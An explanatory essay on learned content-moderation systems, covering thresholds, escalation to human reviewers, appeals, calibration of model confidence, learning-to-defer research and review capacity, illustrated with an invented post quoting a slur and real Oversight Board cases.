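# When automated moderation should hand cases to people, and who should decide its rules

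## What is a learned moderation system, and where do people enter it?

Content moderation means finding posts and accounts that break a website's rules and acting on them by deleting a post, hiding it, attaching a warning, or suspending its author. Large platforms now do most of this with software. A learned moderation system is software that uses a model to judge posts or accounts, and the model takes its standard either from examples that people have labelled or from a written policy. Platforms have used models trained on examples since about 2016, according to Bernard's *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025). *Trading nuance for scale*, an analysis of 439 million decisions by eight very large platforms in Europe, found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of them automatically.

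People still write the rules, label the examples, check doubtful posts and hear complaints. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) write in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that people on the big platforms now mostly review edge cases and appeals and, increasingly, label training data. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since announced a further shift towards AI, which Aswad, Carozza and colleagues discuss in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Escalation means passing a case from the model to a person, or from one person to a more senior one. A reviewer is anyone who decides an escalated case.

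We can follow an invented post through a moderation system. A man on a tram shouts an ethnic slur at a woman. That evening she posts his exact words, including the slur, and adds that nobody in the carriage looked up. Her post quotes hate speech to complain about it.

Meta's rules allow this in principle. They ban slurs but let people use one to condemn it or report on it, provided the intention is clear. The woman never explicitly condemns anything, so hers is a borderline case, which the model or competent people could reasonably decide either way. In 2017 the NZ Herald reported complaints that Facebook censors minority users who call out racism, and gave the example of Francie Latour, who had repeated the words of a man who verbally assaulted her children. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) cites similar complaints from Black activists.

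### Two kinds of model

The older kind of model is a classifier. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify, 2025) describes how a platform builds one. Policy staff turn the rules into guidelines. Annotators follow the guidelines to label a large set of posts, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that its outputs fit the labels. The model never receives the policy text. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the classifier can only infer the policy from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest.

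The classifier's scores therefore depend heavily on the labels. If nearly all the training posts that contained a certain slur were labelled as attacks, the tram post will probably get a high score, regardless of the guidelines on quotation. Labels are also less reliable than one might expect. Kiritchenko and colleagues report that van Aken and colleagues (2018) questioned 10–15% of the manual labels in two widely used datasets. When the policy changes, somebody has to retrain the classifier, often on old labels, because relabelling everything is impractical.

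The newer kind is a large language model, a general-purpose text model like those behind chatbots, which takes the written policy as input along with the post. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and outputs both a conclusion and the reasoning behind it. A gaming forum can write its own rule about posts on cheating. A platform that wanted to protect the tram post could add a line allowing people to quote slurs aimed at them, and the line would apply to the next post without any retraining.

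The model may not apply the line as its writer meant it. Palla and colleagues warn that changes as small as punctuation, or bullet points in place of paragraphs, can significantly alter the output. Neumann and colleagues add that a platform's policy is only one layer of the model's instructions, and that the company that built the model writes the layers with higher priority. OpenAI concedes that its model is too slow and expensive to run easily on all content, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select content for the slower model to examine.

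In practice the two kinds overlap. At Meta, Liu, Lu and colleagues gave language models the policy and also trained them on labelled posts, rewarding correct labels and sound reasoning (*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, 2025). A few hundred examples often did as well as conventional training on tens of thousands. Those few hundred therefore matter, and policy makers produce them by labelling the first batch themselves to define what counts as correct. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who go on to produce a few hundred labels a week.

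### Scores, thresholds and errors

Either kind of model can give each post a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the post breaks the policy. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, lightly simplified, the system treats a post as a violation when

P(violation | instruction, policy, post) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. The model supplies the probability. People choose τ, by trying values on labelled posts until the mix of errors meets whatever target they have set.

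A system that escalates needs two thresholds. Suppose a platform removes posts that score 0.90 or more, leaves up those below 0.40 and sends everything between to reviewers. For 1,000 posts, 50 of which really break the rules, the result might look like this (the counts are made up):

| Score | What the system does | Posts that break the rules | Permitted posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and above | removes the post | 30 | 3 (wrongful removals) | 33 |
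| 0.40 to 0.89 | sends it to a reviewer | 12 | 45 | 57 |
| Below 0.40 | leaves it up | 8 (missed violations) | 902 | 910 |
| Total | | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A wrongful removal is action against permitted content, and a missed violation is forbidden content that stays up. Here 30 of the 33 automatic removals are right, or 91%. Engineers call that share precision. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about the same level for Facebook at the end of the first half of 2026 (Instagram's was 92%), though Meta's figure covers removals by reviewers as well as by software. Precision does not count the 8 missed violations. A high percentage can also still mean many mistakes on a large platform. Around 2021 Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, and the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its content decisions, pointed out that even 99% accuracy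 would mean a million mistakes daily.

Suppose the tram post scores 0.72, so it goes to a reviewer along with 56 others. The reviewers are falling behind, so the platform lowers its removal threshold to 0.70. If 8 of the 12 violations in the queue and 15 of the 45 permitted posts score above the new threshold, the queue shrinks from 57 posts to 34, and the software removes 38 violations instead of 30. Wrongful removals rise from 3 to 18. The woman's post is one of the 18, although neither the rule nor the model has changed.

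This depends on doubtful posts getting middling scores, which may not happen. Liu and colleagues found that when a model writes out its reasoning first, its scores bunch near 0 and 1, because the reasoning often contains the conclusion. A doubtful post can therefore get an extreme score and not reach the review queue. Their main remedy is to run the model several times on the same post and average the scores.

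### The queue and the people who work through it

Under the original thresholds, the post waits for a reviewer, and whether anyone can read it in the meantime depends on the platform. If the platform reviews posts before publication, nobody can. According to TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), when an automated check flags a video but is inconclusive, moderators look at the video, and it goes up only if they find no violation. On the live-streaming site Twitch, a tool called AutoMod similarly withholds a risky chat message until one of the channel's moderators approves or denies it. This review delays people who did nothing wrong, and in a live chat the delay can make a message worthless.

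Review after publication starts when a user reports something or when a post spreads. TikTok, for example, may send videos with many views to moderators for another look. Permitted posts appear immediately, but so do forbidden ones, and the people targeted by those posts have to endure them until a moderator reviews them. Review on appeal comes last and happens only if somebody asks for it.

Meta ranks cases for review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, rather than by when they arrived. A post about a tram journey by someone with forty followers may therefore wait a while. If another user reports it, a person may never see the report, because Meta's software closes some reports automatically.

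The first reviewer is usually a paid moderator who works for the platform or, very often, for a contractor. In 2022 Meta said its partner companies had over 15,000 reviewers at more than 20 sites, covering over 50 languages. Each reviewer works through an assigned queue of posts. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, cases that need more context go to teams with the right language or subject knowledge, who can pass them up to experts in Global Operations or Content Policy. For the tram post, those experts would have to decide something like whether a quotation without any condemnation makes the speaker's intention clear enough.

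Reviewers can only judge what their screens display. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* cites an earlier case, about a poem from Argentina, in which moderators misread a post of several images because the review tool did not display all of them. If a review tool cut off the last line of the tram post, a reviewer would see little more than a slur.

On Twitch, streamers appoint volunteer moderators from the channel's community. Neumann and colleagues note that in communities that govern themselves, volunteers also write the guidelines and argue about them among themselves. Volunteers tend to know who is speaking to whom. Paid moderators, by contrast, apply rules that other people wrote, though policy staff sometimes test drafts on them first.

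### Appeal

If the reviewers take the post down and the woman appeals, the case goes back to a moderator. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that users in the European Union have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them.

If the second moderator agrees with the first, some users can still seek outside review. Users of Meta's platforms can appeal to the Oversight Board, and people in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It hears complaints about content left up as well as content taken down, so its decisions give some evidence of violations that platforms missed. In the year to March 2026, it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts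 that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them (Euronews, 2026). The sample includes only disputes that people felt strongly enough to pursue, so 70% is not an estimate of how often platforms err in general.

A post restored on appeal can be removed again. In November 2021 an Instagram account devoted to queer narratives in Arabic culture posted pictures of insulting words for effeminate men, saying it wanted to reclaim them. Meta removed the post, restored it on appeal, removed it again after another user reported it, and restored it a second time after an internal escalation. Three moderators had found a violation. The Oversight Board called the removal a clear error. Meta has since let users add context to their appeals, which should help someone in the woman's position. But the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five more broadly similar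 posts that Meta restored only after the Board raised them.

### Three levels of decision

So far, the reviewers have settled single cases. What happens to the tram post also depends on how the threshold and the rule are set. The threshold determines whether a person looks at the post at all. The rule consists of the definition of a slur, the exceptions, the list of banned words and, for a classifier, the labels that stand in for all of these. Decision power is the ability to settle a matter rather than only be consulted about it, and different people can hold it for single cases, the threshold and the rule.

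A Kenyan case shows how the levels differ. In January 2024 Meta changed its rule by adding "tugeges", a derisive term for certain voters from the Kikuyu ethnic group, to its list of slurs. Meta can set its software either to queue a detected post for review or to remove it outright. It chose removal for listed slurs in Kenya, well ahead of the 2027 elections, and that choice serves the same function as a threshold. Then in early 2025 a user wrote a comment mocking a politician's supporters as "tugeges". The software removed it, and a moderator upheld the removal on appeal.

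The moderator applied the list correctly, but the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* concluded that the list itself was wrong, because many Kenyans by then used the word to criticise blind political loyalty. Meta restored the comment in July 2025, five months after the user posted it, once the Board's questions had led Meta to take the word off the list. Better reviewers would have helped with the Arabic post, where people misapplied a rule that already contained the right exception, but in Kenya they would just have enforced a bad rule more reliably. Meta's accuracy figures would probably not have shown this problem either, because the people who check a sample of removals judge them against Meta's own policies, as Meta's *Precision* explains.

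Even the Board can bind Meta only on individual posts. Its recommendations about rules and procedures are not binding, and 73 of them were still "in progress" in May 2026. On Twitch, streamers choose who decides cases, and when AutoMod launched they could also pick one of four levels of strictness (Twitch, 2016). This gave a channel some control over the threshold, but none over the model or what the four levels meant.

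Suppose a reviewer reads the tram post properly and leaves it up. The following week, another woman quotes the same slur for the same reason. Her post also scores 0.72, but the platform has since lowered its threshold to 0.70, so the software deletes the post without any reviewer seeing it. The reviewer of the first post had no vote on the threshold and cannot write an exception into the policy. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, reviewers' decisions also train the software, so enough restored posts might eventually lower the score that a quoted slur gets. But the reviewer does not choose how much those decisions count. The two women have even less influence, since they can only appeal individual decisions.

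## How can a system tell which cases are worth a human review?

The tram post reached a reviewer because its score, 0.72, lay between the platform's two thresholds. A middling score is only one sign that a model may be wrong, and it can mislead. To use reviewers' time well, a platform needs a decent estimate of how likely the model is to be wrong about a given post. It also needs to know how the harm from a mistake compares with the effort of a review.

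### Why a model can be in doubt

A model can be uncertain because it lacks the right training examples, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. For example, if users invent a new spelling of a slur, no training post contains it, so the model's score is close to a guess. Staff can remove most of this uncertainty by labeling a few hundred posts with the new spelling and retraining the model. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, discusses a case of epistemic uncertainty called novelty, in which an input is so unlike the training data that the model's answer may be worthless. The causes it lists include changes over time and inputs designed to fool the model. Moderators see a lot of both, since people who want to post slurs have an incentive to respell them.

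Another kind of uncertainty, which researchers call aleatoric, remains no matter how many posts the platform labels. If half the training posts worded like the tram post were abuse and half were complaints about abuse, another million such posts would only make the estimate of one half more exact. In Hendrickx and colleagues' terms, the model is missing a feature that separates the two groups, perhaps the woman's earlier posts or her friends' replies. A reviewer who can open her profile may settle the case in seconds, but one who sees only the text may do no better than the model. A model can also be too simple for the pattern it has to learn, in which case a better model would help but more data would not.

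Some cases are also uncertain because the rule itself is unclear, and neither labels nor context will fix that. Meta lets people quote a slur to condemn it if their intention is clear, but it is unclear whether this covers a writer who never explicitly condemns the slur but whose disapproval is obvious to any reader. Somebody has to decide what the rule means. Until they do, annotators will label such posts inconsistently, and the model will learn from those labels.

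### Signals of doubt

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) have a language model answer with a single digit: 0 if the post does not break the rule, 1 if it does, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the policy's definition is inconclusive. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, so a platform can read off each digit's probability. Here are invented probabilities for the tram post and another post with the same top score.

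| | Yes | No | Not enough evidence | Policy does not say | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram post | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.22 bits |
| Other post | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.86 bits |

The top probability is just the largest of the four numbers. The margin is the gap between the largest and the next largest, so for the tram post it is 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54. Entropy takes in all four:

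H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For the tram post, the four terms are 0.34, 0.45, 0.19 and 0.24, which add up to an entropy of 1.22 bits. Entropy is zero if one answer has all the probability, and 2 bits if the four answers are equally likely. An even choice among about 2.3 answers would give 1.22 bits.

The two posts tie on top probability, but the tram post is more doubtful by entropy and the other post is more doubtful by margin. When there are only two possible answers, all three signals rank posts in the same order, so a platform that asks its model a yes-or-no question can use any of them.

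A platform can also ask the model to rate its confidence. Bachar and colleagues ask for a number from 0 to 100 and a verbal band from "very low" to "very high". This works even when the company running the model does not reveal the model's probabilities. But the model generates the number as text, and according to *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), the number may reflect habits from training, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of whatever the model has just written.

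Unlike the other signals, answers 2 and 3 indicate why a case is in doubt. Bachar and colleagues would send posts that lack evidence to senior reviewers, and would treat a gap in the definition as grounds for updating the policy or retraining the model. Treating the tram post as a gap in the definition looks right, because a reviewer's verdict on one woman's case would leave the next case just as unclear. However, these answers make up under 5% of the data, and they cannot reveal a policy that is clear but wrong. When the Kenyan user wrote "tugeges", the word was on Meta's list, so a model that applied the list correctly would have answered "yes" with high probability.

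All of these signals come from the model whose answer is in question, so they can be unreliable when a post is unlike anything in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data before the model judges it. Such a filter could catch the new spelling even if the model's score were 0.99. Because the filter doesn't account for the mistakes the model makes, engineers typically use it only to detect unfamiliar cases.

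### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to a thousand decisions, about 800 of them are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Decisions are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose a model is right on 80 of the 100 posts where it reports 90% confidence, and on 55 of the 100 where it reports 60%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.075.

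A badly calibrated model can still help choose cases for review if its wrong answers reliably get lower confidence than its right ones. A platform can then send the least confident 5% to reviewers without knowing how likely each answer is to be wrong. Researchers often measure this ability by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give an AUC of about 50%. But anyone who wants to weigh the risk of an error against the price of a review needs calibrated probabilities.

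The probabilities a model reports can be very inaccurate. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, audited a very cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. When the model reported a 97% chance that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of the raters agreed. Engineers can correct some of this error by fitting a curve from reported scores to observed rates on labelled posts. Yadav's correction cut the calibration error on ordinary traffic from 0.33 to 0.13. Yadav also asked 14 leading models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to state a probability for each of 56 comments. Their errors ranged from 0.05 to 0.19. Fifty-six comments are far too few to rank the models, but the spread suggests that a platform should not assume that an expensive model is well calibrated.

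Several experiments found that models judge their own certainty less well after reasoning step by step. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to assess how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. Searching for evidence helped far more, with accuracy of 89.3%, against 48.7% for reasoning models without search. The size of the effect of reasoning varies by model. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), going from low to high reasoning raised the calibration error of OpenAI's o3-mini by 7 percentage points and that of a Claude model by 2.

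*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) offers a partial solution, at least for models that take images as well as text. Reasoning usually worsened the calibration of the top probability, in one case raising the error from 0.047 to 0.200, but it improved the calibration of agreement among repeated runs in all 16 comparisons. This is consistent with the approach of Liu and colleagues at Meta, who averaged several runs because a single chain of reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1. The drawback is that every post needs several runs.

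Developers may also be able to reduce the overconfidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence statements to a small set of components inside the models, and adjusting only ten of them brought large improvements. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of the errors a model still made after calibration training came with low stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better calibration on 16 benchmarks with another training method. A platform would still have to check the result on its own posts, because borderline posts may not have a right answer the way benchmark questions normally do.

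### When a review is worth its price

Let p be the probability that the model's decision is wrong, e the cost of an error that nobody corrects, and r the cost of a review. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is p × e. If it escalates, and reviewers are always right, the cost is r. Escalation is therefore cheaper when p × e > r, or

p > r / e

If a review costs 50 cents and an error costs $5, the system should escalate whenever the model is more than 10% likely to be wrong.

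The two kinds of error need not cost the same. Write q for the probability that the post breaks the rule, m for the cost of a missed violation and w for the cost of a wrongful removal. Leaving the post up then has an expected cost of q × m, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × w. A review beats both when

r / m < q < 1 − r / w

These are the invented platform's two thresholds, and we can use the formula to work out how much weight they imply for each kind of error. A lower threshold of 0.40 means that a missed violation counts as much as 2.5 reviews. An upper threshold of 0.90 means that a wrongful removal counts as much as 10. When the platform lowered the upper threshold to 0.70 to shorten its queue, the weight of a wrongful removal fell to 3.3 reviews. Deleting the woman's post now counts only a third as much as before, though probably nobody at the company decided that it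 should.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, the system should decline whenever its top probability is no higher than 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and passes everything in between to a reviewer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision here, so precision matters only near the thresholds. The penalty for declining may also differ from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). That suits moderation, since an hour of video takes longer to review than a one-line comment.

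### Would the reviewer do better?

Real reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer would be wrong about this post with probability h, escalating costs r + h × e, and the condition becomes

p − h > r / e

The value of a review therefore depends on the gap between the model's error rate and the reviewer's. Suppose the system is about to remove the tram post, with a 28% chance of being wrong, and a review costs a tenth as much as an error. With perfect reviewers, the gap is 28 points and the post qualifies for a review. If reviewers get 20% of quoted slurs wrong, the gap is only 8 points, less than the 10 needed to justify the cost of a review.

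*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) named this approach learning to defer. It showed that the older reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting an unpigmented form of melanoma, but the doctor working with it is even worse, so the model should answer despite its doubt.

To test the idea, the researchers took real data on reoffending and on patients' health and trained a second model to stand in for the human decision-maker, with some information that the first model lacked. In one experiment, they flipped 30% of the stand-in's answers for one group (younger defendants in one dataset, men in the other), which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The system that learned to defer sent the stand-in more cases from the group it judged well and fewer from the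 other. The best combinations did better than either the first model or the stand-in alone, so a reviewer who is worse on average can still be worth consulting on the cases they judge well.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that when reviews are free and all errors count equally, the best policy defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's top answer. Mozannar and Sontag train a single network with an extra output for "defer", so that training can concentrate on the cases the person gets wrong. The more obvious method is to train one model on the task and another to predict when the person is right, then compare their confidences. On an image task with only 2,000 training examples, the whole system was 70% accurate with the single network and 62% accurate with the two models.

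The advantage nearly vanished on moderation data. Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and simulated reviewers whose accuracy depended on whether the tweet was in African-American English. When the reviewer was less accurate on those tweets, their method reached 92.9% accuracy and comparing confidences reached 92.4%.

In the same experiment, the model alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, by 23 percentage points. For a simulated reviewer designed to be fair, the gap was 3 points. When the system compared their confidence to decide which should judge each tweet, the gap rose to 45 points. Mozannar and Sontag take this as an instance of a known problem, that a system made of fair parts can still be unfair. The gap may have grown because the model flagged many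 harmless tweets in African-American English with high confidence. The fair reviewer would never have seen those, but would have corrected many of the model's less confident mistakes on other people's tweets.

Of the later papers, *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers choosing among several experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers experts who receive advice. For a platform, the harder part is probably getting the data. To estimate h, it needs reviewers' decisions on many posts, along with correct answers for the same posts from a source other than those reviewers. Both of the early papers relied mostly on simulated people, so they show that the method works if reviewers have stable strengths and weaknesses, but not whether actual moderators have them.

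### A test on moderation

Bachar and colleagues assume that reviewers are right and try to predict when the model is wrong. Most of the team works at Zefr, a company that checks content for advertisers. Their base model gives one of the four digits and states its confidence. Software then computes the top probability, margin, entropy and several variants, and adds the stated confidence and two flags for inconclusive answers. When the base model gave an inconclusive answer, they kept the flag but ran the model again and forced a yes or no, so that they could score it as right or wrong.

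A small second model, which they call a meta-model, combines the signals. It is a ridge regression, which chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − (w · f(xᵢ) + b))² + λ‖w‖²

Here zᵢ is 1 if the base model was right about post i and 0 if it was wrong, and f(xᵢ) is the list of signals for that post. The last term penalises large weights. Top probability, margin and entropy carry largely the same information, so without the penalty the regression might give them huge weights that cancel out on the training posts but cause errors on new ones. After a calibration step, the output is an estimated probability that the base model is right. The system sends the post to a human reviewer when that estimate falls below a threshold.

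They tried this on two datasets. One has 1,680 English texts labeled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, which annotators sorted by whether they concern children, death and conflict, or drugs, alcohol and tobacco. They used nine base models: three from OpenAI, three from Google, two Qwen models and a Llama model. All nine are now much weaker than the strongest systems, so the comparison between methods matters more than the scores.

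On the texts, the meta-model separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single signal for all seven models tested. The gain was large for gpt-4o-mini, where AUC rose from 83.6% to 93.5%, and negligible for gpt-4o, where it rose from 90.5% to 90.6%. On the videos, AUC rose for only three of the nine models and fell for six. Most of the falls were under one point, but gemini-2.5-flash-lite dropped from 75.2% to 68.3%. The video test set contained only 45 errors, so small differences mean little. Still, a platform could not assume that the meta-model would outperform top probability on its own videos.

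Bachar and colleagues also removed groups of signals one at a time. Removing the probability-based signals usually hurt most. Removing stated confidence raised their cost measure by roughly 5–15%, so stated confidence helps when combined with other signals, even though it is unreliable alone. The inconclusive flags helped most with two small Gemini models. Step-by-step reasoning inflated confidence and harmed calibration in this study too, and they excluded it from all their reported results.

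### Checking the savings

The reported savings are harder to accept. For gpt-4o-mini on the texts, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 with the meta-model, $132 with the best single signal (the margin) and $127 with no escalation. The $38 comes from a formula that credits each caught error twice.

The total cost should be

error cost × errors missed + review cost × posts reviewed

Catching an error already lowers this total, because the error no longer counts as missed. The printed formula also subtracts the cost of each caught error, so it counts that saving twice. Suppose two errors would cost $1 each and a review costs $0.64. If the system escalates one error and misses the other, the total is $1.64, compared with $2 if it escalates neither. The printed formula gives $0.64. The subtraction would be correct in a sum of savings relative to never escalating, but that sum should not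 include the missed errors.

The published figures allow a rough correction. The test set had 135 errors, which cost $127 without escalation, or about $0.94 each. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 times that, or about $0.60. The number of errors each method caught follows from their accuracy scores.

| gpt-4o-mini, texts | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors missed | Published cost | Corrected total |
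|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0 | 0 | 135 | $127 | $127 |
| Margin | 331 | about 113 | about 22 | $132 | about $220 |
| Meta-model | 148 | about 100 | about 35 | $38 | about $122 |

The numbers are not entirely consistent. An earlier version by Bachar and colleagues gives 150 errors, which would mean about $0.85 per error and $0.54 per review. Using that count, or working back from the published costs instead of the accuracy scores, puts the meta-model's total between $118 and $127 and the margin's between $207 and $229. Either way, the meta-model costs much less than the other methods of choosing posts, but it saves at most a few dollars compared with never escalating.

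The gain is small because of the cost rule. If a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, it saves money only when the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong. About 68% of the posts that the meta-model escalated were errors, barely above that threshold, compared with 34% of those that the margin escalated. Results were worse with other base models. With gemini-2.0-flash-001, the meta-model escalated 238 texts, and reviewing them would cost about $143, more than all the errors combined. On the videos, 80 reviews for gpt-4o-mini would cost about $48, while all 45 errors cost $42.

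The double credit probably led to a poor threshold. Under the printed formula, a review seems worthwhile once the chance of an error passes 32%, half the true break-even point, so the system reviewed too many cases. With a higher threshold, the method might save more. The paper also recalculates the costs for other prices of review, but that check is inconclusive. For gpt-4o-mini, the result falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178 as reviews get more expensive, but with the decisions held fixed, the formula can only go up.

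The other questionable number is the $0.94 cost of an error. Bachar and colleagues estimated it from the business a company loses when customers leave over undetected errors. It doesn't include the harm to a person whose post is wrongly removed or to the target of a threat that stays up. If an error cost $10 and a review still cost $0.60, never escalating would cost $1,350, the meta-model about $440 and the margin about $420. The margin would cost less than the meta-model because the extra errors it catches would outweigh the cost of its 183 extra reviews. The assumed cost of an error can therefore change both whether escalation is worthwhile and which method is best.

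### Errors and disagreements

A platform might also want a person to decide cases where people disagree about a post. Yadav tested whether the same signal can also identify these cases. The cheap model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment, including whether it was toxic overall and whether it was an insult, a threat or an attack on someone's identity. Confidence in the overall answer did not help find the comments that divided raters most, with an AUC of 46%. The model often had high confidence on sarcastic comments that divided raters. A measure of its uncertainty across six narrower questions did much better, with an AUC of 75%.

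That measure does not work well in every case. It fell to 52% on a hate-speech dataset from another platform, presumably because the six questions did not match what people there disagreed about. With Perspective, Google's specialised toxicity model, ordinary confidence tracked disagreement better than the six questions did.

When Yadav tried to minimise cost instead, the ranking reversed. Escalating by ordinary confidence reduced costs, while escalating by the six questions did about as well as choosing posts at random. Confidence did well partly by luck, because the model's miscalibration happened to put its most doubtful scores near the point where the cheapest action changes. Applying the cost rule directly to corrected probabilities worked equally well without relying on that coincidence.

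The costs in that experiment were 5 for a missed violation, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. Yadav used the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability of a violation. Under the formula for two kinds of error, review is then the best choice for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, and removal is best above 0.5. When raters split evenly on a comment, removing it and reviewing it both cost 0.5. Raters could easily split this way on a slur that someone quotes or reclaims, and these costs don't favor review over automatic removal. A platform that wants people to decide such posts has to assign a separate value to human review.

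## What happens when there are more doubtful cases than reviewers?

The cost rule picks out the posts that deserve a review, but there may be nobody free to review them. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. That is 4 million posts per reviewer per month, or about seven for every second at work. If the software escalated just 1% of them, a reviewer would have 14 seconds for each post.

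When reviewers are this scarce, reviewing one post means not reviewing another. The platform gives up whatever the other review would have achieved, which is worth more than the reviewer's wages. If 600 posts pass the cost rule and reviewers have time for 200, the platform needs a way to choose which 400 the model will decide alone.

### Ranking under a fixed capacity

Suppose first that the platform has a batch of posts and a fixed number of reviews, and that waiting does no harm. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, derive a formula for how often the model and the reviewers together get the right answer:

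system accuracy = model accuracy + (share reviewed × share of reviewed cases the model had wrong)

The formula assumes that reviewers are always right, so a final decision is correct if the model was right, or if the model was wrong and a reviewer saw the post. The product in brackets represents the mistakes that reviewers fix.

A model that is right about 95% of 10,000 posts makes 500 mistakes. Suppose reviewers have time for 2% of the posts, or 200. If the model was wrong about 40% of those, the reviewers fix 80 mistakes and accuracy rises to 95.8%. If it was wrong about only 15%, they fix 30 and accuracy rises to 95.3%. Picking the 200 posts at random would fix about 10, for 95.1%. At the 15% rate, the platform would need 533 reviews to fix 80 mistakes, so a better ranking of which posts to review can replace a lot of staff.

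The ranking matters even more when reviewers make mistakes, because the gain from reviewing a case is the model's error rate minus the reviewers', as it was for single posts. If reviewers get 10% of cases wrong, the better ranking adds 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.8, and the worse one adds 0.1 instead of 0.3.

Moderation teams commonly rank comments by toxicity score and review the most toxic first. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this with reviewing the most uncertain first. If q is the model's probability that a comment is toxic, their uncertainty score is q(1 − q), which is highest when q is one half. The tram post, at 0.72, would get an uncertainty score of 0.20. A post at 0.98 would get only 0.02, so ranking by uncertainty would move it from ahead of the tram post to far behind it.

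They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussion-page comments, about 10% of which were toxic. They then tested the classifiers on other Wikipedia comments and on about a million comments from some 50 English-language news sites, where about 2.5% were toxic. To simulate a reviewer, they replaced the classifier's answer with the dataset's label. The share of comments reviewed ranged from 0.1% to 20%.

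When comments were ranked by uncertainty, the share of reviewed comments that the model had misclassified rose by over 30 percentage points. If reviewers saw 2% of comments, that increase would add 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, or 60 more correct decisions in every 10,000. The combined system's AUC, here the chance that a random toxic comment outranks a random harmless one, rose by about 0.01. There was little room for more on Wikipedia, where the models alone scored 0.97. A related measure that is more sensitive to rare toxic comments rose by about 0.05. On Wikipedia, changing the ranking improved AUC more than any of the tested changes to the model.

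These results are somewhat dated because all the classifiers were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. A modern model would make fewer mistakes and different ones, but the formula doesn't depend on the model. Measured by accuracy, the usual toxicity-first ranking overtook uncertainty-first once reviewers could see more than about 10% of the Wikipedia comments. On the news comments, this happened at about 5% with one of the two training methods.

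Kivlichan and colleagues think this happened because the models flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones, so a reviewer who works through all the flagged comments will eventually find most of the mistakes. With perfect calibration there should be no crossover, because the comments with scores nearest one half would also be the most likely to be mistakes. The crossover suggests that the models were too confident when they labelled comments toxic.

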